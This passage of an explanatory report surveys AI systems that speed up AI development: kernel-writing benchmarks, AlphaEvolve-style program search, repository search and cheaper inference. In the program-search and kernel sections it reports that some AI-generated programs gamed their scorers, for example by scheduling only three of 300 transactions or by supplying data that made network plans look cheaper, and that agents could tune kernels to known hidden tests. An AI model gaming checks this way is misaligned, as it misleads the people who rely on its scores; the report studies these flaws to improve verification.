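These results do not refute the speed-ups reported for AutoKernel and CUDA Agent, which test and rewrite their kernels many times. In KernelBench-Verified, a model wrote each kernel in one attempt and could not compile, run or time it. A human engineer's first draft would probably be slower than PyTorch quite often too.

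Revision also gives an agent more chances to exploit a flaw in the test. Zhang, Yu and colleagues point out that an agent told which hidden inputs it failed could adjust its kernel to those inputs without fixing the underlying fault. CUDA Agent's average speed-up of 2.11 times over torch.compile may be sound, but KernelBench-Verified can't show whether it is unless someone runs the same kernels through it.

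### Distance from the hardware limit

Any software baseline becomes easier to beat as it ages. Lin and colleagues instead measure how close a kernel comes to the fastest time the chip allows, which they estimate with the roofline model. Their problems come from 124 AI models, and the score for each problem is:

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

T_k is the kernel's running time, T_b is the baseline's and T_SOL is the estimated limit (SOL stands for "speed of light"). A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 50 / (25 + 50) = 0.67.

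In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch had almost no correlation with its distance from the theoretical speed limit (r = 0.10 on logarithmic scales). Some kernels were 10 times as fast as PyTorch but could in theory still be made 10 times faster.

Part of the reason is that PyTorch's distance from the limit varies widely. *SOLAR* (2026), a paper on the tool that produces these estimates, reports that PyTorch takes on average 4.3 times as long as the limit on KernelBench's single operations and 54.6 times as long on its complete networks. A kernel twice as fast as PyTorch would therefore take about twice as long as the limit in the first case and about 27 times as long in the second.

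SOL-ExecBench still needs a baseline for the midpoint of its scale, so Lin and colleagues had an AI agent improve the PyTorch code for each problem over several rounds and kept the fastest valid version. CompoundingKernel's average speed-up of 4.40 times is measured against this kind of baseline.

### Comparisons with production and expert code

For a company that already runs well-tuned kernels, the most useful baseline is the kernel it would replace. Yang and colleagues had six AI agents write kernels for the 30 operations in their benchmark, using 440 shapes based on real use. The kernels were for XPU-A, the paper's name for a chip not made by NVIDIA. The agents had to write in FlyDSL, a language that hardly appears in the models' training data, so the test also measured how well they could learn a new language.

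GPT-5.5's measured speed-up depended heavily on the baseline. On the median operation, its kernels ran 3.06 times as fast as torch.compile but only 0.85 times as fast as the production kernels. Weighted by GPU time, they reached 10.7% of the hardware limit, the highest of the six agents. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to the production kernels, at 0.99 times their speed.

Production kernels can also be far from the limit, so the 10.7% figure is less bad than it sounds. On one small attention task, a kernel that was 1.27 times as fast as the production version reached only 0.4% of the limit. Most of the runtime on tasks this small is launch time, which the roofline model leaves out, so the comparison with production kernels is more informative here.

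Yang and colleagues also measured how much GPU time was spent in the agents' own code. Qwen3.7-Max produced correct results for 84.8% of shapes, but its FlyDSL code accounted for only 43.8% of the GPU time. Much of the rest went to existing PyTorch or vendor kernels that it called. Calling existing kernels may suit a user who only wants the right answer, but correct results obtained this way are poor evidence that a model can write kernels.

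The agents did much better when they could revise their work. Yang and colleagues built a system that lets a model profile its kernel, change one thing at a time and start over when it gets stuck. The system has a library of 298 reference kernels and 244 documents on optimisation. They tried it with two models on three operations, and all six kernels beat the production version. With Opus 4.7, speeds on the three operations rose from 0.04, 0.78 and 0.71 times production speed to 1.31, 1.17 and 1.27 times.

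This is a small experiment, with one shape per operation and one timed run per kernel. The library included a reference kernel for one of the three operations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from revision and how much from good examples.

*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of revised kernels. It covers 26 tasks for which experts had already written fast kernels, and gives each agent up to 350 turns per task on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. Scores are speeds relative to the first correct kernels that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, wrote for the same tasks. A failed task counts as 0.5.

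| Kernels | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 0.056 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| Human experts | 2.33 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |

Without guidance, GPT-6 Astra wrote kernels that were about 15% faster than the experts'. Its kernels were about 48 times as fast as PyTorch, and the experts' were about 42 times as fast. Nearly all of the gain in an accurate headline of "48 times faster" was therefore already available from the experts' code. The other four models fell well short of the experts on their own, so the result depends heavily on the model.

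The guidance explained the expert's design for each task but contained no expert code. It covered three things: the algorithm, how data should move through the chip, and which low-level techniques to use. All five models improved, including the strongest. Qu and colleagues saw no benefit when they made their agents read reference material, but that material was about writing kernels in general.

One task also exposed a weakness in scores based on the hardware limit. Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, repeatedly transforms a large rectangular matrix. The expert's version does most of this work on a smaller square matrix and returns to the large one only twice, which takes much less arithmetic. The roofline estimate is based on the amount of work in the original PyTorch code, so a kernel that uses a better algorithm can run faster than the estimated limit. When this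 happened, some SOL scores rose above 1 and others became negative, and Li and colleagues decided not to report them. Distance from the limit is a good measure of how well a kernel carries out a given calculation, but not of whether a better calculation exists.

GPT-6 Astra's lead over the experts is the strongest sign so far that AI-written kernels can improve on good human code, but some of that lead may come from specialisation. Li and colleagues picked the tasks and compared the agents with one expert implementation per task across every shape. Their rules for the Muon task let an agent write a separate kernel for each matrix size, whereas experts who write for a shared library usually have to handle sizes they cannot know in advance. Yang and colleagues saw the same effect in one of their attention tasks, where the production kernel reached only 36% of the limit because the shape fit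 the chip poorly. In such cases, a specialised kernel can beat general code without being a better design overall. A developer who runs the same shapes all day still benefits, but the gain may disappear when the next model uses different ones.

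## What does code search contribute?

"Code search" can mean program search, which looks for a better program, or repository search, which looks for the right file in existing code. Google reports that program search has saved it computing time in several parts of its AI work. Better repository search mostly makes coding agents cheaper to run.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Early systems for evolving programs changed and combined them according to handwritten rules, which were hard to design. A language model can replace those rules.

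Google DeepMind used this idea in FunSearch, a system from 2023 that found new mathematical constructions. FunSearch could rewrite only a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from a small language model, and larger models did not help. AlphaEvolve, its successor from May 2025, can edit hundreds of lines in any programming language, usually needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

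1. The user supplies a seed program, which has to run but can be a poor solution, and an evaluation function that gives any program one or more scores.
2. The user marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest stays fixed.
3. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program and several other earlier candidates from its database and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The user can add instructions, equations or research papers.
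4. A language model proposes changes to the parent, each consisting of a piece of old code and its replacement. In 2025 AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidates quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
5. The evaluation function runs the new program, starting with small, easy tests. Only candidates that do well go on to the harder ones.
6. The new program goes into the database with its scores. The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.
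7. The loop starts again from step 3.

Kernel-writing agents run a similar loop, but AlphaEvolve accepts any problem whose solutions a program can score. Novikov and colleagues tested the design on two mathematical problems by always giving the model the seed program instead of earlier candidates. The results were clearly worse on both.

### What Google has gained from it

One of AlphaEvolve's simplest results is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if half its processors are idle. For each machine with room for a job, the rule calculates:

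score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. If a job would take 50% of both, the score is −3. If it would take 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory, the score is −5.25, because the job would leave a lot of processor capacity free but little memory. Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then introduced it in all its data centres. On average, it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

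AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. The kernel divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the size using half of a set of shapes from real use, and Google kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one Google's experts had written, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The search took days. The engineering work it replaced takes several months according to Novikov and colleagues, but weeks according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper.

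In another project, AlphaEvolve edited GPU code that a compiler had already optimised. It made a version of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, up to 32.5% faster. The code runs a model rather than training it. Automatic tests checked the results on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

In the fourth result, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software that turns such designs into circuits found the same saving independently, so the chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

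In most of these projects, AlphaEvolve had to beat code that engineers or compilers had already optimised, a much harder baseline than PyTorch's default mode. But Google reported these figures itself, and outsiders cannot check them without access to its systems.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed more uses. Google now regularly uses the system to design TPUs. In two days, it found better rules for deciding which data to drop from a full cache, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage. Among outside customers, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger trained and ran its models of atomic forces about four times as fast.

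These customers gained far more than the 1% Google reported for Gemini, perhaps because their code was less well tuned to begin with. The update does not describe their baselines or give a new figure for Gemini's training time.

### Open systems and the cost of a candidate

Several open systems use the same kind of loop. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, tried to make do with fewer candidates. The three work at Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer. ShinkaEvolve gives each earlier program a weight and picks parents in proportion to it:

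weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(F − F_med))) × 1 / (1 + N)

F is the program's score, F_med is the median score, λ is a constant and N is the number of new versions the search has made from that program. The search therefore picks high-scoring programs more often, but gradually moves on from those it has tried many times. ShinkaEvolve also rejects near-copies of existing programs before running them, and relies more on whichever language models have produced the biggest improvements.

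One test problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's published result within 150 candidates, while Lange and colleagues say earlier systems typically needed thousands. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a paper on another open system, reports better results than ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with the same budget. CodeEvolve also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine. On public test problems, then, open systems have roughly caught up with the 2025 version of AlphaEvolve.

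The number of candidates is a poor measure of how many tokens a search uses, however. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 runs of three open systems on five tasks. Evolutionary search used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens per candidate, because the prompt has to include earlier programs. A fresh attempt, where the model sees only the task description, used 4,000 to 6,000. Researchers usually compare the two methods at equal numbers of candidates, which gives evolutionary search about six times as many tokens.

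When Oved and colleagues gave evolution and fresh attempts the same number of tokens, evolution was at most 5% better in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. It was 23% to 28% better in the other three, all of which involved the same geometry problem. Small leads can still matter, since AlphaEvolve's circle-packing record was only 0.07% better than the previous one. Evolution would probably do better with a larger budget, because it was still improving when the comparison ended, while fresh attempts had levelled off. Its advantage seems to depend mainly on whether further edits can keep improving a good program for the task.

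Results also vary widely between runs of the same system. *TurboEvolve* (2026) names this variation as one of two main obstacles to practical use, because it takes many expensive runs to tell a real improvement from luck. The other obstacle is the number of candidates.

### Why program search needs a good verifier

Program search has to check every candidate, so it works best when each check takes little computing. If a check takes 10 seconds, 1,000 candidates need less than three hours of computing. If a check takes 100 hours, which Novikov and colleagues consider feasible for AlphaEvolve, the same search needs 100,000 hours.

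Lange and colleagues ran into this problem when they used ShinkaEvolve on a question from AI research. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and it tends to overuse some of them unless training includes a correction. The team used ShinkaEvolve to search for a better formula for this correction. They had to train a model with 556 million parameters on 2 billion tokens to score each candidate, so they stopped the search after 30 rounds. The best formula also did better than the established one in a model about five times as large.

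That result is encouraging for a short search, but a developer cannot train a frontier model to test each candidate. It has to search with small models and rely on the results carrying over to larger ones. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, which applies a similar loop to the training code of a small language model, has the same limitation.

The verifier also has to be hard to exploit. One task in Oved and colleagues' experiments was to schedule 300 database transactions. A search system produced the best program, which scored five times as high as the best fresh attempt but scheduled only three of the transactions. The search then spread this trick to other programs, and in the worst run the 69 best programs all used it. Once the researchers required every transaction to be in the schedule, the system's best score fell from 5.06 times that of the best fresh attempt to 1.02 times.

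On another task, the programs had to plan cheap data transfers across a network. The scorer calculated the cost from network data that the programs supplied, so some programs made their plans look cheaper than they were. Running these programs again gave the same wrong score, and the researchers found the error only by comparing the data with the real network. In all, three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task.

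Google avoided much of this risk in two of its most useful applications by limiting what AlphaEvolve could change. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that already have room for the job. The tile-size rule changes how a kernel divides up a calculation without changing the calculation, so a bad candidate for either rule could waste resources but not give a wrong answer. For the FlashAttention code, where a mistake could change the output, Google also had experts check the final version.

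Writing a verifier can take a lot of human work. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes many months of effort to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. People often realise they left out a requirement only after a program has violated it.

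Much of AI research cannot be scored cheaply and reliably. Programs cannot easily determine which question is worth studying or why an experiment gave a surprising result, and some ideas show their value only in large, expensive training runs. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to define, such as simplicity, but Novikov and colleagues have not optimised it for evaluating ideas this way. Program search therefore covers the part of research where people have already decided what to improve and how to measure it.

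### Finding code in a repository

A coding agent cannot fix a bug until it has found the code responsible. It can search in three main ways:

- Keyword search looks for exact words. The standard tool, grep, lists every line that contains a given piece of text. BM25, a ranking method, puts files near the top if they share rare words with the query.
- Embedding search uses a model that turns the query and each piece of code into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. It can find code that shares no words with the query, but it needs an index of the repository.
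- In agent-driven search, a language model runs a search, reads some of the results and uses them to decide what to look for next.

*Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. When a description of a change used the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the right file first and embedding search ranked it seventh. With the change's original title, which included the words "DOC" and "docs", BM25 favoured documentation files and ranked the right file eighth, while embedding search ranked it first.

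Embedding search usually does much better than BM25 on benchmarks, but Xue and colleagues found that much of its lead came from how researchers run the comparison. On 472 issues from Python projects, embedding search scored 0.532 on a scale from 0 to 1, and BM25 scored 0.411 when it searched small chunks of code. BM25 scored 0.498 when it searched whole files, and 0.613 when a language model first added likely function and file names to the query. The language model may have seen these public projects in training, in which case the last score would be lower on private code.

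A better ranking is only useful if it helps the agent finish its task. In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 14 billion parameters, also called CodeGrep, to search repositories. To test this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, they kept the coding agent the same and changed only the list of files it received at the start.

| Source of suggested files | Suggestions that were relevant | Tasks solved | Rounds per solved task | Tokens per solved task |
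|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.8% | 23.0 | 631,000 |
| BM25 | 37.5% | 25.2% | 22.9 | 763,000 |
| Embedding search | 44.5% | 25.8% | 23.2 | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep | 67.7% | 27.0% | 19.6 | 514,000 |

The share of relevant suggestions comes from a separate test. In each round, the agent takes an action and reads the result, so the number of rounds is a rough measure of the time it needs.

CodeGrep had little effect on how many tasks the agent solved. With its suggestions, the agent solved 39 tasks that it had failed without them, but failed 33 that it had solved without them. This net gain of six could easily be chance. The reduction in rounds and tokens is more convincing. On the 96 tasks that the agent solved both with and without the suggestions, it used 9% fewer rounds and 15% fewer tokens with them. These counts appear to cover only the coding agent, so CodeGrep's own searches would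 offset part of the reduction.

One bug in Django, a web framework, shows where the savings come from. Without suggestions, the agent searched for "oauth2", a word from the bug report that did not appear in Django's code. It gave up after 74 actions and 3.2 million tokens. With CodeGrep's list, it opened the right file on its sixth action and fixed the bug after 15 actions and 307,000 tokens. Poor suggestions can increase token use, as BM25's did, because the agent reads irrelevant files.

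A faster search engine would save almost no time. In *Better Call Grep* (2026), keyword search took less than 0.02 seconds on average. Agents spend their time deciding what to search for and reading what they find.

The search method can matter more when the task is answering questions about code. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Aktas, 2026) compared embedding search with a popular design in which a second agent explores the repository using grep and returns a summary. The main agent answered 65.2% of questions correctly with embedding search, compared with 46.2% with the second agent. Embedding search also cost less than half as much per correct answer.

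Small models also seem to benefit more from help with search. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), small agents trained to search by meaning found the right files more accurately, and with fewer searches, than similar agents trained with grep. The agent Chen and colleagues tested was also small by current standards, with 30 billion parameters. Across 96 tasks, Xue and colleagues found that the choice of language model mattered more than the choice of search tool.

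Agents may also ignore a tool that could help them. In a pilot for *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), researchers gave agents a tool that shows which functions call which others. Across 20 tasks, the agents seldom used it and mostly relied on grep.

Most of these tests use public projects, whose function and file names a language model may already know. A model would have more trouble guessing the names in an AI company's private code, so good search tools could save more there than they do in the tests.

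## How does cheaper inference speed up AI development?

Better repository search lets an agent finish a task with fewer tokens. Developers can also make each token cheaper by getting more output from the same chips. They now run models at many points while building new ones, so these savings can lower the cost of training and research as well as of serving customers.

### Why generating text is slow

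A language model generates one token at a time because each token is part of the input for the next. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's weights from main memory again.

A model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, occupies 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100 reads memory at 3,350 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights once per token takes about 4.8 milliseconds and limits a single user to about 210 tokens a second. Each token also needs roughly two calculations per parameter, or 16 billion, which an H100 running at its peak rate could finish in 0.016 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units would therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time.

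Reading a prompt is much more efficient than generating output because the model already has all the prompt's tokens and can process thousands of them in one pass through the weights. Rollouts and research agents are expensive because they tend to produce long outputs.

### Four ways to get more from the same chip

Batching processes several requests at once. If the server computes the next token for 32 users together, a single pass through the weights yields 32 tokens instead of one. In the example above, the arithmetic takes less time than the memory traffic until the batch reaches about 300 requests. Batching doesn't change the model, so quality stays the same apart from tiny rounding differences, but it can make individual users wait longer.

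Servers avoid repeated work by storing part of the attention calculation. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, its keys and values. These do not change as the text grows, so the server keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. The output is the same as if the model had recalculated them, but the cache takes up memory. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, needs about 131 kilobytes per token, or about 1 gigabyte for a conversation of 8,000 tokens.

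The cache also limits batching, because each conversation has its own and the chip has to read it for every new token. For 32 conversations of 8,000 tokens, the caches take up 34 gigabytes, twice as much as the weights. Reading both takes about 15 milliseconds, so the chip produces at most 2,160 tokens a second, 11 times the maximum of 196 for one such conversation.

Requests that start with the same text can share the part of a cache that covers that text. This helps agents, which may call a model dozens of times during one task and send the same instructions and history each time. A change near the start of the history would make the cache unusable from that point on. The software that runs OpenAI's agents therefore adds new material only at the end, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026).

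Lower numerical precision reduces the memory each number takes up. With 8-bit weights, the example model takes up 8 gigabytes instead of 16, and with 4-bit weights it takes up 4. The chip reads the weights two or four times as fast and has more room for caches. But rounding loses information. The damage is often small at 8 bits and harder to avoid at 4. It may show up only on long problems, where one wrong step can ruin the answer, so a test of short, easy questions could miss it.

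Speculative decoding uses a second, much smaller model to guess the next few tokens. The main model checks all the guesses in one pass, keeps them up to the first one it rejects, and adds one token of its own. If the small model guesses k tokens and each has the same chance a of being accepted, the average number of tokens per pass is:

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ

With four guesses and an 80% chance for each, that comes to 3.36 tokens. If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass through the main model, the four add 20% to the time, and the speed-up is 3.36 / 1.2 = 2.8 times. The standard rule for accepting guesses preserves the main model's output probabilities, so the method need not reduce quality. It works best with small batches. In a large batch, the arithmetic units are already busy, so checking extra tokens takes time away from other requests.

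### AI systems that make inference cheaper

KernelEvolve, an agent system at Meta, writes kernels for the models that rank advertisements on the company's platforms. Meta runs more than 1,500 of these models on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA chips. An expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel for one hardware platform, according to Meta's paper *KernelEvolve* (2025). Like Kernel Forge, the system uses tree search, and models such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 write the code. Public language models were not trained on code for MTIA, so KernelEvolve also adds relevant parts of the chip's documentation to the prompt.

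Meta's blog post about its *KernelEvolve* system (2026) gives two results for whole models. On NVIDIA GPUs, inference throughput (the amount of work per second) for an ads model called Andromeda rose by more than 60% over a version that already used torch.compile and vendor libraries. At 1.6 times the throughput, the same traffic needs 37.5% fewer chips. On Meta's MTIA chips, training throughput for an ads model rose by more than 25%. Both results are Meta's own figures.

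Individual kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as their PyTorch versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, a plain form of attention ran 4.6 times as fast. The speedup again depended on the baseline, as the team's tests of a one-dimensional convolution show. This operation looks for patterns in a user's recent activity. PyTorch's standard version is slow, so engineers often rearrange the data to use faster two-dimensional code.

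| Chip | Speed-up over the standard version | Speed-up over the engineers' workaround |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA v3 | 6.54× | 4.71× |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54× | 1.06× |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77× | 1.35× |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75× | 1.25× |

KernelEvolve's largest gains were on Meta's own chip, where the existing libraries are least mature. The kernels also suit only the sizes that Meta uses in production. On one much larger, randomly chosen size, the H100 kernel ran at 0.49 times the speed of the workaround. The system switches back to the vendor's library in such cases.

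Having a kernel at all can matter more than having a fast one. Meta's ads models prepare their input data with more than 200 different operations. If a chip has no kernel for one of them, separate CPU servers must run it. For one model on MTIA, this raised 99th-percentile latency from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

Meta also expects KernelEvolve to improve with use. The system saves successful techniques for later searches, and Meta trains smaller models on records of past searches. The blog post does not report how much faster later searches have become.

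Ad-ranking models score a list of candidates instead of writing text, so most of these gains do not apply directly to building frontier language models. OpenAI's results are more relevant. GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026, rewrote kernels that OpenAI uses to serve its models. OpenAI reports that this and Sol's other kernel work cut the total cost of serving by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on the small model that guesses its tokens, then launched and monitored that model's training, which made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Engineers also used Sol to choose settings such as batch size for each kind of workload. They had previously relied on rough rules because there were too many combinations to test.

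A 20% cut in cost gives 1.25 times as much output per dollar. Multiplying that by 1.15 for the better guesses would give 1.44 if both gains applied to all of the work, but guessing tokens doesn't reduce the time spent reading prompts. OpenAI describes its efficiency gains as compounding but hasn't published a combined figure.

These successes may not be typical of the model's work on inference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents working on their own completed 79% of researchers' tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving.

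### How the savings reach AI development

Faster rollouts shorten reinforcement learning. Suppose, for illustration, that rollouts take 70% of a training step, and scoring them and updating the weights takes the other 30%. If rollouts become twice as fast, the step takes 30 + 35 = 65% of its original time, so it is 1.54 times as fast. Even instant rollouts would make it only 3.33 times as fast. The real share depends on how long the rollouts are, how long the model waits for tests and other software, and how the developer divides chips between the stages.

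Rollouts also vary in length, and a simple training system waits for the longest one. As the shorter ones finish, the batch shrinks, until the chip is reading all the weights to produce a few tokens. Speculative decoding is especially useful at that point. But the main model changes with every training step, so the small model needs regular updates or its guesses get worse.

Lower precision is riskier when a system trains on rollouts than when it serves customers, because rounding errors can affect the trained weights as well as individual answers. If the system rounds the weights for rollouts but not for training, the rollouts come from a slightly different model than the one it is updating. The training method may assume that the two are the same, and the mismatch can make training unstable.

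Research agents can benefit from both cheaper and faster inference, but the two sometimes conflict. Processing more requests in one batch lowers the cost of each token but can slow down every agent that sent one. If an agent makes 30 calls one after another, an extra second per call adds half a minute. Cheaper tokens let a researcher run more agents at once, which helps when the work splits into independent parts, such as testing many experimental settings. They help less when agents spend most of their time waiting for something other than inference, as kernel-writing agents do.

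Agents already use enough inference for its cost to matter. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, agents ran for less total time than the researchers worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At $2,400 a day, inference would cost $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its list prices, but at this scale a 20% saving pays for a lot of extra agent time.

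Evaluation uses a lot of inference too. Running an agent five times on each of 500 software tasks, at 600,000 tokens per attempt, takes 1.5 billion tokens. At $2 per million tokens, that costs $3,000. If the price halves, the developer can test twice as many versions of a model for the same money, or make ten attempts at each task instead of five. With twice as many attempts, the random error from differences between attempts falls by about 29%, which makes it easier to detect a real improvement of a few per cent. Cheaper inference does not reduce the cost of having people check the results.

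### Price per token and price per task

Token prices are an unreliable guide to the cost of getting work done, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. If someone repeats a task until it succeeds, the average cost is:

cost per solved task = price per token × tokens per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 50,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each solved task then costs $1.00 on average. A new model costs $5 per million tokens, uses 200,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so each solved task costs $1.25, or 25% more, even though the price per token has halved. The new model could still be the better choice if it finishes sooner or solves tasks the old one never could.

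Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper depend on what they hold fixed. One approach tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which can fall quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and the GPT-5.6 family in July, and it claims that Terra, the family's middle model, matches GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. But a model that matches an older one on benchmarks may do worse at other work. The best model can also stay expensive while older levels of ability become cheap, and AI developers usually want the best model for difficult research.

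Another approach is to track what customers pay per token. One index of spending on language models fell from more than $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to $0.99 on 5 September, according to IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI gasta $7,000 dólares al día por investigador en tokens*. An average like this is weak evidence of better technology, because it can also fall when customers switch to cheaper models or when competition pushes prices down while the cost of running the models stays the same. For a company that uses its own models on its own chips, chip-hours per completed task matter more than either kind of market price.

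### What happens to the savings

If the price of inference halves, a laboratory that uses the same amount spends half as much. If it triples its use instead, it spends 50% more and gets three times the output. Economists call this increase in use a rebound effect. OpenAI's use of inference for research has grown enormously.

In July 2026, OpenAI stated that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, and that internal agentic token use had grown about 22-fold (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*). Since a share cannot exceed 100%, coding inference must have used at most 1% of research compute at the start of the period. The two growth rates are hard to compare because the token figure may cover a wider group of staff, as OpenAI mentions growing use in teams such as sales and finance. OpenAI cautions that these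 figures do not measure research progress on their own.

Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about once a month. Between September and October, daily use rose by 62% for the median researcher but by 105%, to $23,000, for heavy users at the 90th percentile.

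Cheaper inference explains only some of this growth, and the published figures do not show how much. Over the same period, OpenAI's models became more capable and the company gained more chips. Its business customers also moved towards stronger models. From April to November 2026, weekly requests to frontier models grew 3.5-fold per active user, while all requests grew 1.4-fold, according to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*. Departments where GPT-5.6 improved most on a benchmark of office work tended to increase their use of frontier models faster, although the correlation was modest (0.34 across 19 departments). Isolating the effect of price would require a price cut on an otherwise unchanged model.

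Extra use can still speed up research if the agents do useful work. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers consider the agents worth a large share of the chips they could otherwise use for experiments.

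Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and development and half to serving customers. When coding agents use more of the research half, less is left for experiments and training, unless total capacity grows fast enough to make up for it. Cunningham and colleagues treat inference and experiments as separate inputs to research, either of which can become a bottleneck. Cheaper inference eases this competition because the same agents need fewer chips.

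OpenAI's researchers seem to find new uses for spare chips quickly. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The number of GPUs that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in the following week, but growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers would probably be just as quick to use chips freed by more efficient inference.

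## Can AI systems generate good benchmarks?

Cheaper inference lets developers test their models more often, but a test can become useless within months. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced very hard mathematics problems, of which the best models solved less than 2%. By June 2026, the leading model solved 87% of a corrected version of the main set, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks. Once the strongest models all score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, and developers can no longer use it to tell the models apart.

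A high score on a public benchmark can also partly reflect memorization, because models train on text from the web, which may include the tasks and their solutions.

AI systems can write new tasks much faster than people can. If a task comes with a verifier, developers can also use the task for reinforcement learning, with the verifier's result as the reward. A task generator can therefore speed up both training and evaluation, although each needs separate tasks. AI systems are already good at producing training tasks in bulk. A benchmark that measures progress accurately is much harder to make, and experts often get it wrong too.

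### Turning a bug fix into a task

Most automatically built software tasks start on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user describes a problem in an "issue", and a programmer proposes a fix in a "pull request", often with tests. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, turned such fixes into OpenSWE, a set of 45,320 Python tasks:

1. **Collect source material.** The team gathered pull requests from Python projects with at least five stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. It kept those that had a written issue and changed more than the tests.
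2. **Write the task.** The issue becomes the task description, and the model receives the code as it was before the fix.
3. **Build the environment.** Old code often runs only with particular versions of other software. One agent reads the project's installation instructions, and another writes a recipe for a container, a package that holds the code and everything it needs to run.
4. **Write the checker.** A third agent writes a script that runs the tests for this issue, and adds tests if the original ones leave gaps.
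5. **Prove that the task can be solved.** Ordinary software runs the script twice. It has to fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. Another agent reads the results and sends faulty tasks back to step 3 or 4.
6. **Filter by difficulty.** GLM-4.7, an open model, attempted each task four times. The team kept the tasks it solved once or twice. A task that it never solves may be impossible, and one that it always solves has little to teach.
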